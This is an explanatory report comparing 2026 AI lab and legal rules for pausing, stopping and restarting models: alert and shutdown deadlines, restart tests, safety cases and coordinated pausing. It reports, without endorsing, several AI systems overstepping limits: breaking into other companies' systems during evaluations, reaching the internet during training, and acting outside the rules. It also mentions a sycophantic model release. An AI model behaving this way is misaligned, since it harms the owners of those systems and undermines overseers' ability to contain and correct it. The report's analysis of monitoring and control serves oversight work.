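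The next table sets the limits beside what happened on 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room.

| Step | Limit in OpenAI's rules | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 30 minutes from when monitoring finds a concern | Within 15 minutes of the behaviour |
| Decision to pause | 30 minutes from the alert | About 2.5 hours |
| Output stops | 35 seconds from the order (announced in November) | Automatic stop failed, manual stop worked |

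OpenAI met its first limit easily. The 30-minute rule for decisions seems to have applied to this alert, and if so, the run continued for about two hours too long. Staff may have believed the automatic stop had worked, since somebody had acknowledged the alert almost immediately.

More harm can also occur while the decision to stop a model is being made than during the shutdown itself. OpenAI has had as many as 10,000 AI agents work together on a single mathematical problem. At a hypothetical rate of one action per agent every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and 3.6 million in the hour that the two 30-minute limits allow. Making the 35-second shutdown instant would make little difference to that total.

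OpenAI's system now stops a training job without waiting for a human decision if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. It also calls the security team. Knight lacked a similar automatic limit. The automatic stop works because contact with the internet is easy to define and never allowed in training. People still have to judge deception because it is much harder to define.

### What has to happen before a restart

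After the July incident, OpenAI first restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each workload separately. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Safety and alignment work moved to the new systems first, which helped because researchers needed it to judge whether the rest could resume.

In September OpenAI set two conditions for ending the pause. It had to confirm that its fixes worked and complete further attempts to defeat them in testing. These conditions are better than a fixed waiting period because they require testing for the fault that caused the stop. OpenAI also now has its strongest models attack the containment continually. But OpenAI itself chose the tests for ending the pause and judged the results. Waymo did the same before its robotaxis returned to the freeways in June, and they drove into closed lanes again.

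OpenAI did not resume training the model from the September incident and planned to replace it with a new run that included alignment improvements. Discarding a run is the closest thing in training to a rollback, and it costs much more than restoring a saved version of a product. If OpenAI had only repaired the environment, it would have kept a model that might already have learned from acting outside the rules.

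OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases of that quality an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

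### How other companies' policies compare

A usable stopping rule needs a trigger, someone with authority to act, a deadline and a test for restarting. OpenAI's rules for research runs have all four, but its rules for releases are less exact. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. According to Fortune (2025), the four-person panel led by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has the authority to halt releases.

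Anthropic's policy has become less strict about pausing. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. TIME reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders judged both that the company led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If they judged the risk significant but another company was ahead, Anthropic would not have to stop.

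When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That confidence was hard to justify fully. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic had found evidence that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations.

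On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The start moved to January, and the delay covers that model's pretraining, not all of Anthropic's research (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but kept its existing models on sale.

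Anthropic's delay was in one respect the most cautious of the year's pauses, because the company did not wait for something to go wrong. It is also the hardest to turn into a rule, because if no observation triggered it, nobody can predict what would trigger the next one.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case before releasing it. In its February 2025 framework, Microsoft more directly promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

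| Policy | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Restart test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research runs | A serious alert that staff cannot show to be false | Safety, security and research teams | 30 minutes to decide, 35 seconds to stop | Checks on each workload |
| OpenAI, releases | High or Critical capability | Company leaders, under a board committee | None | Sufficient safeguards |
| Anthropic | Leaders' view of its lead and of the risk | Company leaders | None | Not specified |
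| Google DeepMind | A critical capability level | Internal councils | None | An adequate safety case |
| Microsoft | A risk it cannot sufficiently reduce | Executive officers | None | Safeguards that match the risk |

The missing deadlines matter more for a model that customers are already using than for an unreleased one, because waiting is the safe option before a release. None of the four companies has published a time limit, comparable to OpenAI's 35 seconds, for stopping one of its public models.

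### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to report problems. Far fewer provisions require anyone to stop a model.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. A company could meet these deadlines while the model kept running.

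Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework, so a clear promise to pause a model becomes partly enforceable once the framework includes it. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to keep such promises vague or leave them out.

The European Union's AI Act goes further, especially for systems it classes as high-risk, such as many of those used to choose staff or assess borrowers. Once the rules for these systems apply, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. An operator that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

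The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. The European Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. The Act sets no capability level that triggers automatic withdrawal, so the outcome depends on how quickly officials learn of a danger and agree on it.

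OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can use to go beyond the law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the governance framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. OpenAI's pauses began far below that level. The September incident caused no known deaths or large losses, so a company that used the legal definition as its threshold for pausing would not have stopped.

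California's SB 1047, the best-known American kill-switch bill, would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Even that bill dealt mainly with the ability to stop a system, which Knight also had.

Amodei now wants Congress to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. His plan also includes risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, and limits on AI that improves itself (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI also supports common international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

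### Earlier proposals, from 2023

Researchers had proposed much of this before any lab had to do it. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues advised choosing triggers in advance, mainly for models that customers were already using. OpenAI's 2026 rules follow that advice but apply it to training.

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and tells the other developers, who pause similar work. The companies then study the dangerous capability and resume once they have adequate precautions. The paper considers several ways of organising this, from voluntary action under public pressure to a legal requirement.

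Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a company that finds a dangerous capability pauses work and announces it, and other companies then pause too. In August 2026 OpenAI found a dangerous capability, paused some work and announced it publicly, but Anthropic replied that it had no need to pause. The scheme depends on the other companies stopping, since otherwise the company that tests most honestly loses the most time.

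A newer idea is to keep a lab's own staff on older models, which resembles a permanent rollback. The AI Futures Project, a research group, has suggested that companies use only models trained at least nine months earlier for AI research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a wait that would begin at ten days and might rise to 90. A company would file a digital fingerprint of the new model with an auditor. Until the wait ended, staff could use that model only for safety tests and would do their other work with an older version that had completed its wait.

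In an emergency, when a harmful model is already causing damage and a newer one could counter it, the proposal would let the auditor release the newer model early for that purpose alone. A fixed wait is easy to check because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of the evidence. But some faults take longer than that to appear, particularly in models that work together or over long periods. The proposal suggests lengthening the wait as models improve.

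### Who judges the trigger

Companies decide for themselves whether most of these triggers apply. OpenAI's staff judge whether an alert is false, and its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Even honest staff and leaders may lean towards continuing, because they have worked on the model and want it to succeed. In 2025 OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update despite doubts among its testers.

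Supporters of safety cases would answer this by requiring outside auditors to accept the company's argument. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that this would work. He writes that nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while under pressure to approve. He expects this to make dangerous work seem legitimate. He also compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks.

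Westover's first objection is serious, and OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, which supports part of it. The objection applies to every rule that depends on judging a model's overall safety, but it is much weaker against narrow triggers such as contact with the internet, which an auditor can check in a log. However, narrow triggers cover only the dangers that somebody has listed.

Anthropic has begun to work with independent evaluators who have access similar to employees'. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants other companies to do the same. Such evaluators could report that a company had ignored its own trigger for stopping a model, which would help in a case like that of 20 September, when the alert reached staff quickly but the run continued. Their reports would help less if they could not order a stop themselves.

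### Whether a company can afford to stop alone

A lab that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up. OpenAI's framework reflects this pressure by letting the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed. The requirements could therefore become weaker when the industry as a whole has become more dangerous.

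A joint pause would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. In September, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was considering one with rival labs. He and Amodei later both called for slower development, and TechSpot reports that their calls have helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competition law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so companies may need governments to approve or require a coordinated pause.

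Amodei and his critics disagree about how much slowing is enough. He considers a full pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and he believes careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks reaching very low risk would take many years of slower work. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates an international agreement.

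They disagree mostly about how long the safety problems will take to solve. A six-week delay helps if the work takes months, but no single company's pause can be long enough if it takes many years. Mowshowitz (2026), in the critical commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. The pauses of 2026 cannot settle the argument, because each lasted weeks and the companies kept selling their best released models throughout.

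### Customers who depend on a model

OpenAI's pauses stopped models that customers did not have or research that they did not see, so they did not test O'Brien and colleagues' warning about models that many other services depend on. Pausing a model that a hospital or bank relies on without notice could itself cause harm, and an operator might reasonably hesitate.

The companies' best reply is that pausing a model before release makes a later pause less necessary. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra harmed no customer, whereas withdrawing it in November might have broken thousands of products. This is a good argument for strict rules before release, but some faults appear only when millions of people use a model. To deal with those faults, a company needs an older model it can switch to quickly, and customers need to have already tried that model.

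A company can often stop only part of a system, for example by switching off tools or cyber-related answers while leaving ordinary writing help running. After a release, OpenAI searches for groups of accounts that misuse a model, so it can remove dangerous users without removing everyone's access.

### Whether any rule covers a change in the world

OpenAI made each of its stops because of something involving its models or the systems that contained them. Models broke into another company's computers, a test suggested a new capability, a model reached the internet, and a planned release failed internal checks. None of the company policies compared above has a trigger for a sudden event outside the company, such as a war, an epidemic or the discovery of a flaw in widely used software.

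A sudden change in the world can make an unchanged model more dangerous. Critical cyber capability is defined by what a model can do against well-protected systems, so whether a model meets the definition depends partly on how good the world's protection is. Suppose a model can exploit one rare kind of flaw, and a popular program then introduces that flaw on millions of computers. The model might now qualify as Critical, although its weights haven't changed since it passed its tests. A company that runs its evaluations only on new models would not learn this from them.

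Some existing measures would help indirectly. For example, OpenAI's searches for misuse might detect attackers using a model in a new way. The competition clause in the Preparedness Framework does apply to an outside event, a rival's release, but it allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards.

The European duty on operators of high-risk systems comes closest to covering a sudden change in the world. It applies when an operator has reason to think that using the system presents a risk, whatever the cause. A bank whose credit model became dangerous because of a sudden recession could not defend itself by saying that the model had not changed. The Act does not impose an equivalent duty to suspend on businesses that use a general-purpose chatbot outside the high-risk categories.
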